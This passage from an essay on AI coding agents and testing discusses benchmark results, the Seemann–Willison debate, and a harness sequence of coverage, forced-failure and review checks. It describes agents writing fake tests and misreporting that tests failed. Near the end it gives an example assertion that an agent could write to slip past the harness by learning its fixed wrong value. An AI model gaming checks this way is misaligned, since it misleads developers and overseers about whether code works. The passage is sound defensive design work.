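The changes in the number of issues solved were not statistically significant, but the two models told to write no test files used far less text. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

The results don't rule out a benefit from the tests. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 issues, and the researchers say they haven't established equal effectiveness. On the 713 occasions when Kimi or DeepSeek wrote a test file under the old prompt but not under the new one, the models lost 91 solutions and gained 59 under the new prompt. This difference leans towards a small benefit from writing tests, but it may have other causes, because the cases were grouped by what the models did in the runs and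 each model ran only once per prompt.

Agents in the "no test files" runs could still run the project's existing tests or try code directly on the command line, so writing fewer files didn't necessarily mean they tested less.

The benchmark also can't measure the main value of a lasting test suite, because it scores each fix once and then discards the code. If `late_fee` were part of it, nobody would edit the function six months later and accidentally divide the result by 100, so a test that could catch that mistake wouldn't raise the score. The study supports letting agents skip test files when they only need to investigate a bug, and deleting any they do write before anyone merges the change, but it doesn't support leaving `late_fee` without a permanent test.

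Willison (2026), by contrast, calls automated tests "no longer optional" with coding agents. He argues that the old excuse, that tests take too long to write and keep up to date, no longer holds when an agent can do the work in minutes. His argument is about tests that protect a growing project, so it is compatible with the benchmark results. He also assumes that the tests are good, which Mark Seemann doubts.

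### Seemann's objection and Willison's experience

Seemann, the programmer whose article on blog.ploeh.dk compared unread tests with machine code, starts with the old problem of how to know that test code works. He answers that running a test before the feature exists is a small experiment. The programmer predicts that the test will fail, runs it and sees whether it does. The expected failure doesn't prove the test correct, but it gives some reason to trust it.

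People who ask a language model to write tests for existing code usually skip this experiment. The tests pass, which Seemann considers "hardly a useful criterion". Reading them might help, but people who find tests a chore are unlikely to read them carefully. He concludes that such tests are "mere ceremony" without human engagement.

Seemann offers three remedies. People can temporarily break the code and see whether a test fails. They can have the model do test-driven development one step at a time, review each test, see it fail, and check that the model doesn't alter the test while making it pass. Or they can write the tests themselves and let the model write the code, although Seemann thinks this is probably unrealistic because most people dislike writing tests. He has no faith in a fast loop where people only see the test results change between red and green.

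Willison has had better results. He works in Python, where models have seen many good pytest tests. He finds that once a project has clean basic tests, the agent's new ones tend to match their quality. The most common problem he sees is duplicated set-up code, which he doesn't think matters much. When a project has no good tests to copy, he tells the agent to download one of his other projects and imitate its tests.

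Like Seemann, Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, wants a test that fails when someone reverts the change. He also requires manual testing. For a change to a page's styling, he often has the agent take screenshots, which is a better way to check the red late fee than searching `fees.css`. Willison's good tests come from projects where an experienced programmer keeps an eye on them, so his experience doesn't refute Seemann's warning about people who don't look at their tests.

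Seemann's argument is weaker on whether a person has to watch each test fail. A harness can put a bug in `late_fee` and record the result more reliably than a tired reviewer can. But it can't determine whether the fee should be 5%, so his demand for human engagement is most convincing for the expected values.

### A sequence for the harness

A harness can combine these ideas with the earlier checks, but it should run the checks itself, because an agent's claim that it saw a test fail is no more reliable than its claim that a test is good.

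1. **Provide a place where the code runs.** For `late_fee`, this means Python and the project's dependencies. For the account page, it means the browser and test site that the agent lacked in the earlier example. Willison, in *Agentic manual testing*, advises never assuming that a model's code works until something has executed it. If the harness can't provide what a test needs, the agent reports "not testable here" and the harness adds the item to a list.
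2. **Require each new test to execute the function's body.** The harness records coverage separately for each test and rejects any test of `late_fee` that runs none of the lines below `def`. This catches fake tests of every kind, including skipped and misnamed ones.
3. **Apply the forced-failure check.** In a temporary copy of the project, the harness makes `late_fee` return -1.0 and rejects any test that still passes. This catches a test that calls the function for show, and one that compares the function with itself.
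4. **Send the remaining tests to a reviewer.** The reviewer compares the expected values with the written rule and goes through the list of things nobody could test.

The coverage check comes before the forced failure because it needs only one run of the suite. Review comes last because a person's time costs the most, and by then the reviewer no longer has to look for missing calls. The record for a change might look like this:

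```text
test_late_fee_behaviour   runs body: yes   fails on -1.0: yes   review
test_late_fee_source      runs body: no                         rejected
test_late_fee_for_show    runs body: yes   fails on -1.0: no    rejected
late fee shown in red     not testable here: no browser         review
```

A stylesheet change has no function body, so the second step doesn't apply. If a browser is available, the harness can still break the styling, as in the last section, and check that the test fails.

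When the harness rejects a test, it should tell the agent why and let it try again, with a limit such as Vaughan's three attempts. After that, it records the function as untested and leaves it to a person. Without a limit, the agent may keep trying until it finds something that gets through. If it learns that the forced wrong value is always -1.0, for example, it could write this:

```python
assert late_fee(31, 200) != -1.0
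```

This test passes both automatic checks because it runs the function and fails on the forced failure, but it would accept a fee of 0.1. Varying the wrong value between runs would catch it. A reviewer would also catch it, because the test doesn't include the expected fee.
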